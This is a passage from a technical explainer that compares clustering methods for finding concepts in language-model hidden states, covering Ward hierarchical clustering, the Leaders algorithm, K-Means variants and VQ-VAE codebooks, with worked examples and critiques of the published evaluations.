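For their concept study, Hawasly and colleagues used scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library for Python. Its source code, by Michel, Thirion and colleagues in *Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering*, shows that the ordinary Ward function calls SciPy, which stores all the pairwise distances. Dalvi and colleagues considered switching to single linkage, which uses the closest pair of points between two clusters, or average linkage, which uses the average over all pairs, but they were wary of the assumptions behind these criteria about the data. Switching would not have removed the quadratic memory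 use within SciPy, and fastcluster's memory-saving routine supports Ward's criterion but not average linkage.

With the memory-saving routine, the 906,000 tokens in the table would fit on an ordinary workstation. But they have about 14 times as many pairs as the 245,000 tokens that Hawasly and colleagues could cluster hierarchically, so the run would take at least 14 times as long if time grows quadratically. Unlike a lack of memory, a long run time doesn't make clustering impossible on a given machine, and it might be acceptable for a single analysis of one layer.

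### Parallel and approximate versions

Using many processors can shorten the run. *ParChain* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) grows a chain from every cluster at once and, in each round, merges all pairs of clusters that are each other's nearest neighbor. It gives exact results for Ward's criterion, and its memory grows linearly with *N*. On a 48-core machine, it ran between 5.8 and 110 times as fast as earlier parallel programs, used up to 237 times less memory, and handled tens of millions of points.

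Part of the speed comes from skipping comparisons. Once the program has computed the cost of one possible merge for a cluster, it can calculate how close another cluster's mean must be to give a lower cost. In the five-point example, joining {5, 6} to {0, 1} costs 25, so any partner with a lower cost must have its mean within 6.1 of 5.5. The point 20 is 14.5 away, so the program never has to compute the cost of joining it, which is about 140. The program finds the means inside this radius with a search tree that divides the space into boxes.

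This works well in few dimensions. In the ParChain experiments, which used data with at most 16 coordinates, the running time was close to quadratic, though the worst case is cubic. Müllner notes that all the fast neighbour searches he knew of lose their advantage over checking every point as the number of dimensions rises. On hidden states with 768 or more coordinates, ParChain would still use linear memory and merge clusters in parallel, but it would probably save much less time by skipping comparisons. Reducing the hidden states to 16 coordinates first would restore some of the speed, but it would change the distances and so possibly the concepts.

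Approximate versions consider only some pairs of clusters for merging. They start from a graph that links each point only to its near neighbours. Scikit-learn accepts such a graph for Ward's method, and then stores and considers only merges between linked clusters. With 50 neighbours per token, 200,000 tokens have at most 10 million links, compared with 20 billion pairs. If the graph has separate pieces, scikit-learn adds links to connect them.

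Building the graph can still take quadratic time. Finding the exact neighbours of every hidden state in a high-dimensional space requires comparing nearly all pairs, although the program need not store the results. Approximate neighbour searches are faster but miss some neighbours. The tree built from the graph can also differ from the full Ward tree, because two clusters with no link between them can't merge, however little the merge would increase the within-cluster variance.

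Some graph-based clustering algorithms run much faster, as the title of *Hierarchical Agglomerative Graph Clustering in Nearly-Linear Time* (2021) indicates. *It's Hard to HAC with Average Linkage!* (2024) gives a running-time bound of O(*mh* log *n*) for average linkage, where *m* is the number of links, *n* the number of points and *h* the height of the tree. The algorithm is fast when the tree is balanced, because *h* is small, but most of the gain disappears when single points join one large cluster one after another, because *h* then approaches *n*. The bound does not cover Ward's criterion.

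### Condensing the data with the Leaders algorithm

Hawasly and colleagues tried a simpler workaround, the Leaders algorithm, which reduces the number of points before hierarchical clustering. The program goes through the hidden states once. If a hidden state lies within a distance τ of an earlier one, it becomes a follower of that one, the leader. Otherwise it stands alone unless a later one follows it. The program then replaces each leader and its followers with their mean. Hierarchical clustering runs on these *M* means instead of the *N* original vectors, so its memory grows with *M*².

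The outcome depends on the order of the data. Suppose τ is 2.5 and the points are 0, 2 and 4. If they arrive in the order 2, 0, 4, both later points follow 2, and the three condense to a single point at 2. If they arrive in the order 0, 4, 2, then 0 and 4 are too far apart to be grouped, and 2 joins one of them. If it joins 0, the condensed points are 1 and 4. The method loses an advantage of hierarchical clustering, which produces the same tree when the data is reordered, apart from ties.

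If the threshold τ is too large, the pass may combine hidden states that belong to different concepts, such as percentages and sums of money, and the later clustering can't separate them again. If τ is too small, too many points remain. Hawasly and colleagues searched for the value that reduced each dataset to between 220,000 and 250,000 points, the most their memory could hold. They therefore chose τ based on memory and dataset size, not on the distances between concepts.

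Condensing also changes the weight of each token. Ward's merge criterion depends on cluster sizes, but scikit-learn's Ward function has no setting for the initial size of a point, so a mean of 50 hidden states counts the same as a single hidden state. For two points that each represent 50 tokens, the criterion should be 25 times the squared distance between them, but the function uses half the squared distance. Dense regions, where many similar tokens condense into one point, therefore have less influence on the tree than they would in the full data. The R version of fastcluster lets the user supply the initial sizes, which would correct this.

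The pass can take O(*N*²) time, since each hidden state may need comparing with all the earlier ones. Hawasly and colleagues used Annoy, a library for approximate neighbour search, to speed it up. Clusters from the condensed data matched linguistic categories better than clusters from a sample of about the same size, so condensing seems to lose less than discarding tokens. Hawasly and colleagues did not include a comparison with the memory-saving Ward routine on the full dataset, which would show how much condensing loses.

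## K-Means and how coherent its clusters are

K-Means compares each hidden state with *K* centres rather than with every other hidden state, so it avoids the memory problem that led Hawasly and colleagues to sample or condense their data for hierarchical clustering. Yu and colleagues hold that this memory saving may come with less coherent concepts. The published comparisons only partly support this claim, and they define coherence so differently that their results can conflict without any of them being wrong.

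### The objective and the two steps

K-Means looks for *K* centres that make the total spread of the clusters as small as possible:

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{h \in C_k} \lVert h - c_k \rVert^2$$

Here *C*ₖ is the set of hidden states that belong to centre *c*ₖ. Ward's criterion uses the same measure of spread. The difference is that hierarchical clustering builds its groups by merging, while K-Means starts with *K* groups and revises them. It picks *K* starting centres, often *K* of the hidden states themselves, and then alternates between two steps:

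1. Assign every hidden state to its nearest centre.
2. Move every centre to the mean of the hidden states assigned to it.

Neither step can increase *J*. Reassigning a point to a nearer centre reduces the distance between the point and its centre, and the mean of a group is the location with the smallest total squared distance to the group's members. The algorithm stops when a round changes nothing or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

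Take the five points from the hierarchical example, 0, 1, 5, 6 and 20, with *K* = 2 and starting centres at 0 and 5:

| Round | Centres at the start | Groups | Centres at the end | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 5 | {0, 1} and {5, 6, 20} | 0.5 and 10.33 | 141.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 10.33 | {0, 1, 5} and {6, 20} | 2 and 13 | 112 |
| 3 | 2 and 13 | {0, 1, 5, 6} and {20} | 3 and 20 | 26 |
| 4 | 3 and 20 | {0, 1, 5, 6} and {20} | 3 and 20 | 26 |

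In the first round, the point 20 pulls the second centre up to 10.33. The point 5 is now closer to the first centre (4.5 away) than to the second (5.33 away), so it moves to the first cluster, and 6 does the same in the third round. Ward's method gives the same two clusters when its tree is cut into two groups.

The final centres are the means of their groups, so they are already the concept vectors. A new token can be assigned to the nearest centre, the same rule that defines the clusters, so K-Means doesn't require a separate classifier like the one Dalvi and colleagues trained. However, the boundary between two K-Means clusters is always a flat surface halfway between their centres, so the algorithm may cut a long or curved group into pieces.

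### Restarts

K-Means can stop at a grouping that is not the best one. For example, given the points 0, 2, 3 and 5 and starting centres at 0 and 5, it finds {0, 2} and {3, 5}, with a spread of 4. Ward's method could not reach this grouping after joining 2 to 3. But if K-Means starts from 2 and 5, it assigns 0 and 3 to the first centre, which moves to 1.67. The point 3 is now 1.33 from that centre and 2 from the other, so it stays, and the algorithm stops at {0, 2, 3} and {5}, with a spread of 4.67, the same as the hierarchical result.

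The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from several random starts and keep the run with the smallest spread. Hawasly and colleagues used ten starts. Yu and colleagues instead repeated their whole experiment with three random seeds, which helps show how much the scores depend on the start. Choosing the run with the smallest spread doesn't ensure that its clusters are meaningful. Two runs with almost the same spread can also divide the tokens differently, so it is risky to base an interpretation on one striking cluster without checking that it reappears from another start.

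### Cost and variants

K-Means computes *N* × *K* distances in each round, each over *D* coordinates, so *I* rounds take O(*NKDI*) time. If the other quantities stay fixed, doubling the number of tokens doubles the time. With 906,000 tokens and 600 centres, each round needs about 540 million distances. The same tokens form about 410 billion pairs, and K-Means would take about 750 rounds to compute that many distances.

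Mini-batch K-Means reduces the work further by reading a small random batch of hidden states at a time. Each hidden state *h* in the batch pulls its nearest centre a little way towards itself:

$$c \leftarrow c + \frac{1}{n}(h - c)$$

Here *n* is the number of hidden states assigned to this centre so far, including the new one. If a centre at 3 has been assigned four points and the fifth is 8, the centre moves to 4. The program only has to hold one batch and the centres in memory. However, early points still affect a centre even if they would now be assigned to a different one, so the final spread is usually somewhat larger than with the full algorithm.

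Spherical K-Means scales each hidden state to length 1 before clustering, so it groups them by direction instead of distance. Given (1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1), ordinary K-Means with two centres groups (1, 0) with (0, 1), while the spherical version groups (1, 0) with (10, 0). Garg and colleagues then multiply each centre by the average original length of its members so that it has a realistic length again, which gives (5.5, 0) for that pair.

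Garg and colleagues used both ordinary and spherical K-Means to set the starting values of a codebook. Ordinary K-Means gave the best start in 7 of 12 settings when they tested the effect of removing concepts. Language models acting as judges slightly preferred the spherical start, which won 62.5% of its pairwise comparisons, against 58.3% for the ordinary start. Garg and colleagues see a trade-off between affecting the model's decisions and making sense to readers. The evidence that the spherical start makes more sense to readers is weak, because each method had only 24 comparisons (two rivals in each of 12 settings), so the two win rates differ by a single comparison.

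There is also reason to expect similar results, because their recipe does not subtract the offset that hidden states in a layer share. When this offset is large, scaling to length 1 mostly removes differences along it and leaves the other differences in about the same proportions, so the distances are much the same in both versions.

Recursive two-way K-Means produces a tree of nested clusters by splitting a cluster in two, then splitting each half in two, and so on. Sometimes an ordinary K-Means run with more centres comes first. Starting from 64 clusters, five rounds of splitting produce 2,048. One pass at every level computes a total of 64 + 5 × 2 = 74 distances per token, compared with 2,048 for one pass of ordinary K-Means with 2,048 centres. Recursive K-Means builds its tree from the top down and can't undo a bad split, just as hierarchical clustering can't undo a bad merge.

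### The punctuation examples

The most specific criticism of K-Means comes from the first version of the VQLC paper, which Yu and colleagues released in February 2026. By June they had rewritten the paper with a different architecture and new tests. The first version compares how each method explains the same prediction. In one example, a RoBERTa model correctly classifies a report about an Olympic swimming relay as sports news. The hierarchical concept contains general sports words such as "taekwondo" and "springboard". The VQLC concept is mostly about swimming, with words such as "freestyle" and "Thorpe". The K-Means concept consists mainly of punctuation and function words.

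Another example is a story about British students spending $1.8 billion a year on drink, which the model wrongly classifies as world news. K-Means again returns mostly punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "is"), while VQLC returns words like "Venezuela" and "Exports", which at least suggest why the model might have linked the story to world affairs. A third example is a negative film review that RoBERTa classifies as positive.

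Yu and colleagues attribute these results to density. They argue that function words and punctuation dominate the dense regions of the space, where K-Means tends to place its centres. This is plausible because every token counts equally in *J*, so a centre with many tokens reduces the total more than one with few.

But this doesn't fully explain why K-Means does worse than hierarchical clustering. Ward's criterion minimises the same kind of spread and also counts every token equally, so it should be affected in the same way. The token filter weakens the explanation further, because it caps how many points each token contributes, so a comma contributes no more than any other common token. The crowding would have to come from function words having vectors that are unusually close together, but Ethayarajh found that the vectors of such words vary with context as much as those of any other words.

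How the examples display clusters and how the method assigns new tokens to them could also produce the same symptom. The examples show a concept with more than one kind of member as its ten most frequent tokens, which favours common words. A cluster could contain dozens of sports terms with five occurrences each, and the reader would still see the commas. In all three cases the token being explained is RoBERTa's classification token, and the K-Means baseline in the revised paper switches to cosine similarity when it assigns new tokens. If the first version did the same, it may have assigned some tokens to a poor cluster when a better one existed.

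These are also selected examples. The first version contains eight side-by-side comparisons, and K-Means returns punctuation and function words in three of them, all from RoBERTa. In the other five it returns whole sentences, and these are more varied than the general criticism suggests:

- For a Qwen prediction about a new finance chief at the software company Red Hat, the K-Means concept really is a jumble, with a sales-tax holiday, a hurricane and a building named after astronauts.
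- For a story about Hewlett-Packard's earnings, Yu and colleagues call the K-Means concept a mixture of unrelated topics. Its sentences concern short-sellers, oil output, a possible takeover of Shell, the US economy and a new chief executive at Dell. All five are about business or the economy, and the model had predicted business news.
- For a film review that RoBERTa correctly classified as positive, K-Means returns five complaints, among them that a film takes forever to reach its end credits.
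- For two short negative reviews in Qwen, it returns negative sentences. The model had misread one of these reviews as positive, so there the concept does not explain the prediction, but the hierarchical concept fails in the same way.

The five complaints about films form a coherent cluster, but that cluster is useless as an explanation of a positive prediction. A coherent cluster can therefore give a bad explanation if the method assigns the token to the wrong cluster. Eight examples out of 400 concepts per model and dataset can show that K-Means sometimes fails, but not how often, or whether it fails more often than the alternatives.

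### Agreement with linguistic categories

Hawasly and colleagues, who scored every cluster instead of choosing examples, provide the main evidence on the other side. For each of three sets of labels, they fine-tuned BERT to label words, clustered the hidden states into 600 groups, and checked how well the groups matched the labels. The first set was parts of speech. The second was the syntactic categories of combinatory categorial grammar, which record what a word combines with, so "sleep" and "devour" get different labels. The third was semantic tags, which describe what a word contributes to the meaning of its sentence.

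A cluster counts as aligned if at least 95% of its words have the same label, such as past-tense verb. Alignment is the share of clusters that pass this test, and coverage is the share of labels with at least one such cluster. Ten aligned clusters of past-tense verbs count ten times towards alignment but only once towards coverage. Coverage is fairly generous, because a label counts as covered even if its aligned cluster contains only a small fraction of the words with that label. Hawasly and colleagues report that other thresholds gave the same pattern.

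They ran two comparisons. In one, K-Means and Ward's method received exactly the same sample of 222,000 to 245,000 tokens. In the other, each method used as much data as it could within 500 GB of memory, which meant the full 797,000 to 923,000 tokens for K-Means and for the Leaders algorithm, the condensing step that prepares data for hierarchical clustering. The results for BERT's last layer, with alignment first and coverage second, were:

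| Labels | Ward, sample | K-Means, same sample | Leaders, full data | K-Means, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 47.8% / 60.0% | 60.2% / 60.0% | 62.0% / 71.1% | 68.3% / 75.5% |
| Syntactic categories | 67.2% / 22.6% | 70.5% / 23.6% | 73.5% / 25.5% | 76.8% / 25.9% |
| Semantic tags | 46.8% / 50.7% | 58.8% / 59.7% | 58.2% / 61.2% | 68.0% / 67.2% |

On the same sample, K-Means had higher alignment for all three sets of labels, with equal or higher coverage. For parts of speech, its alignment was 12.4 percentage points higher, or about 74 more aligned clusters out of 600. For syntactic categories, it was only 3.3 points higher, or about 20 clusters, and with one sample and no repeated runs it is hard to know how much of that difference is chance.

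The table also lets us separate the effect of the method from that of the data. With all its tokens, K-Means is 20.5 points ahead of Ward's method in part-of-speech alignment. The change of method accounts for 12.4 of those points and the additional text for the other 8.1. For syntactic categories, the text contributes more than the method, at 6.3 points compared with 3.3.

Cluster sizes may account for part of the difference. On the same data, Ward's method produced more small clusters and more very large ones than K-Means, with a median of 275 words against 319. Very large clusters are likely to mix labels. Small ones should be easier to align, but Hawasly and colleagues count only clusters with more than five distinct words. If the rejected clusters remain in the total, producing many of them lowers a method's score. Another possible reason is that K-Means keeps reassigning tokens after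 the initial assignment, whereas Ward's method cannot undo its early merges.

Leaders outperformed K-Means in some comparisons. One layer below the last, it had higher alignment with syntactic categories (78.3% against 75.3%) and higher coverage (25.1% against 22.8%). Two layers below the last, its syntactic alignment was higher (79.0% against 75.2%) but its coverage was lower (20.9% against 23.2%). Its lead in part-of-speech alignment at that layer was negligible.

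Hawasly and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical method is better suited to these syntactic categories because they are built up from smaller ones. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why K-Means did better at the last layer, where the labels are the same. Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning has since used the leader rule without hierarchical clustering afterwards.

Two other encoders gave similar results on parts of speech. In RoBERTa, 56.8% of K-Means clusters aligned with a part of speech, compared with 51.7% for Leaders and 37.8% for Ward's method. In XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, the figure was about 56% for both K-Means and Leaders and 44.0% for Ward's method. Ward's method again ran only on the sample, so these figures combine the effect of the clustering method with the effect of using less data.

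An important limitation of the test is that words can share a grammatical label without sharing a meaning. "Died", "smiled" and "explored" form a perfect cluster by this standard because all three are past-tense verbs. A cluster about swimming that mixed names, nouns and verbs would fail, although a reader would find it much more informative. A cluster of prepositions, the kind Yu and colleagues complain about, would get a perfect score. The semantic tags are closer to meaning, but they are also general categories rather than topics.

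Fine-tuning also makes the test easier. It pulls together the hidden states of words with the same label, so they should form compact groups, which K-Means handles well. K-Means produced far fewer aligned clusters in Llama-2-7B, which had no such training, but Hawasly and colleagues did not run Ward's method on that model for comparison.

### Agreement with word senses

K-Means does poorly on a stricter test of meaning. In *To Word Senses and Beyond*, Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024) clustered 52,997 occurrences of 1,560 nouns, using hidden states from the middle layers of BERT's larger version. Human annotators had marked each occurrence with its sense in WordNet. Two nouns should share a cluster if they share a sense, as "test" and "trial" do when both refer to a test of ability, but not when "trial" refers to a court case. Precision falls when nouns share a cluster but not a sense, and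 recall falls when they share a sense but not a cluster. F1 combines the two into one score between 0 and 1.

When Liétard and colleagues clustered all the occurrences together, hierarchical clustering reached an F1 of 0.60 and K-Means 0.56. K-Means had higher recall (0.65 against 0.60) but lower precision (0.48 against 0.61). They conclude that the hidden states do not form the roughly spherical groups that K-Means assumes.

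This result may not apply directly to the dispute about latent concepts, for two reasons. First, the hierarchical method here used average linkage. Ward's criterion shares K-Means's preference for compact groups, so if that preference is the problem, Ward's method should have the same problem. Second, the number of clusters differed, because K-Means was set to produce 1.2 times as many clusters as there were nouns, while the hierarchical method stopped merging at a distance threshold.

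Both scores are also low for the task. A baseline that puts each noun in its own cluster, without using any hidden states, scores 0.61, because 88% of the senses in the data belong to only one noun. On the other 12%, which are shared by two or more nouns, both methods beat the baseline's score of 0.50, and the gap between them shrinks, with scores of 0.62 and 0.60.

The gap also shrinks when the clustering has two stages. Liétard and colleagues first grouped the occurrences of each noun separately, averaged each group, and then clustered the averages. K-Means's precision rose from 0.48 to 0.70, and its F1 reached 0.64, compared with 0.66 for the hierarchical method. Scatter among individual occurrences seems to be what harms K-Means most, and averaging removes some of it.

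With only the first stage, K-Means scored higher, at 0.71 against 0.67. This lead is less meaningful because K-Means gave every noun three clusters, however many senses the noun had. K-Means scored only 0.61 on how well it divided each noun's occurrences into senses, compared with 0.77 for the hierarchical method.

### Recursive K-Means on Qwen

A 2026 experiment applied K-Means to a much larger sample from a decoder-only model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Text from 50,000 documents produced roughly 25 million hidden states at layer 20, about two thirds of the way up the model. The experiment took a random million of these, subtracted their mean and scaled each to length 1. Standard K-Means then formed 64 clusters, and repeated two-way splits divided these into 2,048.

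Even the first 64 clusters had recognisable themes, such as adjectives, place names and biomedical terms. A cluster of nouns split into physical things and abstract or social ones, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Other splits were less successful. For example, one split of the verbs left the forms "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides.

The preposition "in" had several clusters. One contained its uses after a verb, another its uses in medical text, and a third its uses at the start of a sentence. So a K-Means cluster of function words can reflect a distinction that the model makes rather than noise, even if a list of the cluster's most frequent tokens would show only "in".

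The coherence test used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge. In each trial, the judge saw two sets of 20 text snippets, one drawn from a single cluster and the other with one snippet from each of 20 other clusters, and had to pick the set from the single cluster. It was right about 97% of the time across 500 trials per configuration, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was already close to 97% with only 64 clusters.

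The same judge was correct about 79% of the time for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from the same layer of the same model. An SAE is a network that rebuilds each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. This one had 65,536 features.

The comparison with the SAE was unequal because the judge saw the 20 best examples from each group, regardless of how many candidates the group had. With 64 clusters, each had about 161,000 candidates, so the top 20 were the most typical 0.01%. An SAE feature had about 39 candidates on average, so its top 20 were about half of them and included weak examples, which are often hard to interpret. Even with 2,048 clusters, each would have about 5,000 candidates. The 18-point gap may therefore be due as much to how the examples were selected as to the quality of the groups. A fair comparison would use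 the same fraction of candidates from both methods, or sample each group's members at random.

The 97% applies to the members nearest a cluster's centre and is weak evidence about the thousands further out. The task is also easy when a cluster repeats one word or punctuation mark, because twenty snippets that all highlight "in", or all highlight a comma, are simple to tell apart from twenty that highlight different things. The experiment did not run hierarchical clustering on the same data, so we can't use it to rank the two methods.

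A final experiment tested whether the cluster centres affect what the model writes. It replaced the hidden state of a prompt's last token with one at the same distance from the overall mean, but in the direction of a cluster's centre from that mean. One prompt was a line of Java code ending in "import java", which Qwen would normally continue with the name of a standard Java library. When the new state pointed towards the centre of a cluster that mostly contained the token "org" from similar lines, Qwen wrote the names of packages that begin with "org". The other prompt broke off after the word "was". When the new state pointed towards the centre of a cluster of sentence-final full stops, Qwen began a new sentence with a capital letter.

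These are two examples, without a success rate, and the intervention is strong because it replaces nearly everything the model had computed for that token at that layer. They still show that a cluster's centre can contain enough information to replace a typical member. One of the two clusters consisted of punctuation, which greatly affects what a model writes next, even though it doesn't help explain why a model classifies a review as positive.

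### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies define coherence differently. For Hawasly and colleagues it means a shared grammatical or semantic label, for Liétard and colleagues a shared dictionary sense, and in the Qwen experiment a resemblance that a judge can recognise. Yu and colleagues also require a concept to help explain a particular classification. A cluster of prepositions can share a grammatical label and have a resemblance that a judge recognises without helping to explain a classification.

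The choice of tokens also matters. Yu and colleagues capped every word at 20 occurrences, while the Qwen experiment used a million tokens of running text, enough to divide the uses of "in" into several groups. Only 20 occurrences of "in" would leave little to divide and would probably end up in a mixed cluster with other function words. The filter could therefore produce some of the uninformative clusters that Yu and colleagues attribute to K-Means. Running K-Means on the unfiltered text would be a simple way to test this.

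The experiments also use different models and prepare the vectors differently. BERT's hidden states after fine-tuning on the same labels used in the test are a favourable case for K-Means, while noun senses in a model without fine-tuning are a hard one. The Qwen experiment centred and scaled its vectors before clustering, so straight-line distance and cosine similarity ranked the cluster centres in much the same way. The two measures can disagree in the VQLC study's K-Means baseline, and any resulting errors would look like incoherent concepts.

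Only Hawasly and colleagues scored all the clusters from K-Means and Ward's method on the same hidden states, and K-Means did better. Dalvi and colleagues had people read a random sample of clusters from hierarchical clustering, but none of the four studies did this for both methods.

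## Learning a codebook by vector quantization

The codes in a codebook play the same role as the centres in K-Means, but VQLC re-encodes the hidden states first, and trains the encoding network and the codes together, one small batch at a time. If the network left the hidden states unchanged and every update used all the data, the method would be K-Means. Any advantage over K-Means therefore has to come from the re-encoding, the gradual updates or the starting points.

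### The VQ-VAE

VQLC adapts the vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced for images, video and speech. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a compressed version of it. In a VQ-VAE, an encoder turns the input into vectors, the model replaces each vector with the nearest code in its codebook, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the codes alone.

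Van den Oord and colleagues used a codebook of 512 codes to reduce a 128 × 128 pixel image to a 32 × 32 grid of codes, which takes about 1/42 of the space. The rebuilt images looked only slightly blurred. Their speech model, trained without labels for words or sounds, reduced recordings to sequences of codes 64 times shorter. The rebuilt speech kept the words but changed the intonation.

Compression aims to rebuild the image or recording, whereas concept discovery uses the decoder only to train the encoder, and researchers study which tokens share a code. The middle stage is also much narrower in concept discovery, because VQLC gives each hidden state one code, while an image gets 1,024. A choice among 400 codes carries less than 9 bits of information, whereas a hidden state in BERT consists of 768 numbers.

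### One training step in VQLC

Both versions of VQLC start with a residual encoder, which mixes the hidden state *h* with a learned transformation of it. In the first version, Yu and colleagues define the output as

$$z = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mathrm{LN}(Wh + b)$$

*W* and *b* are learned weights, and LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector so that its coordinates have a standard mean and spread. Training also sets α, which must stay between 0 and 0.5, so the original hidden state always makes up at least half of the mix. If *h* is (4, 2), the transformed vector is (1, −1) and α is 0.25, the output is (3.25, 1.25).

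The second step assigns *z* to the nearest code:

$$j^* = \arg\min_j \lVert z - v_j \rVert^2$$

This is the K-Means assignment rule applied to *z* instead of *h*.

Next, the decoder receives the code and tries to rebuild the vector. This causes a difficulty for training. Neural networks learn from gradients, which indicate how a small change in each number would affect the error. A small change in *z* usually leaves the nearest code the same, so the decoder's output doesn't change and the gradient for the encoder is zero. Van den Oord and colleagues get around this with a straight-through gradient. They compute the gradient at the code and copy it to the encoder output as if the two were the same vector. In a program, one can write the decoder's input as

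$$q = z + \mathrm{sg}[v_{j^*} - z]$$

where sg (stop-gradient) marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. The value of *q* is simply the code, but its gradient passes to *z* unchanged.

Suppose the encoder outputs 5 and the two nearest codes are 3 and 8. The decoder receives 3, the closer one. If a slightly larger decoder input would have improved the reconstruction, the copied gradient pushes the encoder output up from 5. Once the output rises above 5.5, it switches to the code at 8, so the encoder can learn to move a hidden state from one concept to another. The gradient is only approximate because training computes it at 3 but applies it at 5.

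The training objective has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.25\,\lVert z - \mathrm{sg}[v_{j^*}] \rVert^2$$

The first part is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the decoder's output and the vector it has to rebuild. The second is the commitment loss, which pulls the encoder output towards its code. In the example, this loss equals (5 − 3)² = 4 and adds 1 to the total. Without it, the encoder outputs could keep growing while the codes lag behind. Keeping *z* near its code also makes the straight-through gradient more accurate.

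The first version measures reconstruction against the encoder's own output rather than the original hidden state. An unrestricted encoder could make reconstruction trivial by giving every token the same output. The upper limit on α prevents this because the output always retains some of the original differences between tokens.

### Moving the codes

The loss trains the encoder and decoder but not the codes. These follow an exponential moving average of the encoder outputs assigned to them. Each code keeps a running count *n* and a running sum *m*. After each batch, both shrink slightly and the new points enter with a small weight:

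$$n_j \leftarrow \lambda n_j + (1-\lambda)\,N_j, \qquad m_j \leftarrow \lambda m_j + (1-\lambda)\,S_j, \qquad v_j = \frac{m_j}{n_j}$$

Here *N*ⱼ is the number of encoder outputs in the batch assigned to code *j*, and *S*ⱼ is their sum. The decay λ sets how slowly earlier outputs lose their influence on the code.

Take a code at 3 with a count of 10, so its running sum is 30. With a decay of 0.99, it receives the points 5 and 6:

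- The count becomes 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2 = 9.92.
- The sum becomes 0.99 × 30 + 0.01 × 11 = 29.81.
- The code moves to 29.81 / 9.92, or about 3.005.

Ordinary K-Means would move the code directly to 5.5, the mean of the two points. Mini-batch K-Means, which counts every point equally, would move it from 3 to 3.42. With the moving-average update, the code would need about 180 batches to get halfway to 5.5, even if the same two points arrived in every batch. The first version of VQLC uses a decay of 0.999, which would move the code only to 3.0005 in the first step.

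The slow movement is useful because sudden jumps by the centres can destabilise an encoder that trains alongside them. *RepCodec* (2023), which describes a method for turning speech into tokens, notes that K-Means and vector quantization minimise the same squared distance but optimise it differently. Mini-batch K-Means also uses moving averages, as *Theory and Experiments on Vector Quantized Autoencoders* (2018) points out, so gradual updates are not unique to codebooks.

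The original VQ-VAE experiments moved the codes by gradient descent instead, using a third loss term that pulls each code towards its encoder outputs. *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* (2020) shows that this rule and the moving average are closely related. If the count stays fixed at 1, the moving average is an ordinary gradient step with a learning rate of (1 − λ)/2. A running count only gives each code its own learning rate, which is lower when a batch contains fewer of the code's points than usual. The moving average therefore doesn't fix badly placed starting codes.

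### What the encoder adds to K-Means

Setting α to 0 makes the encoder's output identical to the hidden state. If each update also uses the full dataset and a decay of 0, every code moves to the mean of its members, exactly as in K-Means. The decoder then has no influence on the groups, because the codes follow the moving average and the decoder can affect them only by changing the encoder's output.

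Yu and colleagues tested whether the encoder matters with an ablation, in which researchers remove or change one part of a method and repeat the test. They ran it for the first version on AG News with RoBERTa, and measured how much a classifier's accuracy dropped after removing the assigned code's direction. They also reported perplexity, roughly the number of codes in effective use. Perplexity is 2 when two codes have equal numbers of tokens and 1.4 when the split is 90:10.

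| α | Perplexity | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.5 | 68.1% |
| 0.5 | 45.2 | 51.6% |
| 1 | 32.5 | 61.3% |
| Learned | 95.5 | 67.9% |

The learned encoder doubled the number of codes in effective use, but the accuracy drop was about the same as with no encoder, so re-encoding the hidden states gained nothing on this test. The α = 0 variant still used cosine distance and some random assignment, so it was not quite K-Means.

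### Unused codes and where to start

Training often leaves many codes without any tokens, a problem known as codebook collapse. The survey *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes it as prevalent. The moving average can't fix this, because when a code receives no tokens, its count and sum shrink by the same factor. The code's position is the ratio of the two, so it doesn't change. A code that starts far from all the data can stay there throughout training.

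In the first version of VQLC, starting from uniform random numbers left very few of the 400 codes in use, while starting from K-Means centres kept most of them:

| Data and model | Codes in use, random start | Codes in use, K-Means start |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, RoBERTa | 20 | 332 |
| AG News, Qwen | 29 | 396 |
| Movie reviews, RoBERTa | 10 | 341 |
| Movie reviews, Qwen | 9 | 396 |

Initializing the codebook with K-Means prevented collapse but made the comparison with K-Means harder to interpret. The codebook moved away from the K-Means solution slowly, so some of its quality may have come from that solution. Yu and colleagues also list the dependence on K-Means as a limitation, because K-Means is sensitive to the random seed.

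The revised version uses farthest-first initialization instead. It takes one point as the first code, then repeatedly adds the point that is farthest from its nearest existing code. If the points are 0, 1, 5, 6 and 20 and the first code is 0, the second code is 20. The third is 6, because it is 6 away from its nearest code, while 5 and 1 are only 5 and 1 away from theirs. This method spreads the codes over the data and starts every code on a real point. However, it chooses outliers such as 20 early, whereas a random choice would favour crowded regions.

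The revised version also recovers codes that fall out of use during training. The usual method is to move an unused code to the position of a current encoder output, where tokens can be assigned to it again. Starting positions then matter less, because a badly placed code can be moved.

Random starting codes sometimes gave better results than farthest-first initialization. On AG News with Qwen, they produced a confidence change of 0.226, compared with 0.195 for farthest-first. This difference of 0.031 is almost four times VQLC's lead over K-Means on the same data with RoBERTa. Initialization can therefore matter more than the choice between a codebook and K-Means, and a single comparison of the two methods may largely reflect how each was initialized.

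### The concept vector is a fresh average

After training, the revised version assigns every token to a code one last time and averages the hidden states in each group. It uses these averages as the concept vectors instead of the codes themselves.

The code would be a poor substitute for two reasons. First, it is an average of encoder outputs, and the encoder may have shifted or rescaled the hidden states. The tests remove a concept's direction from the original model's hidden states, so the direction should be computed in that space. Second, the code is out of date because its moving average still includes points from earlier batches, some of which now have different encoder outputs or belong to another code.

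A fresh average also makes the comparison with hierarchical clustering and K-Means fairer, because they define their concept vectors in the same way. Any difference in the results then comes from which tokens each method groups together. In the first version, the tests removed the direction of the code, so the results depended on both the quality of the groups and the position of the codes.

### From the first version to the revised one

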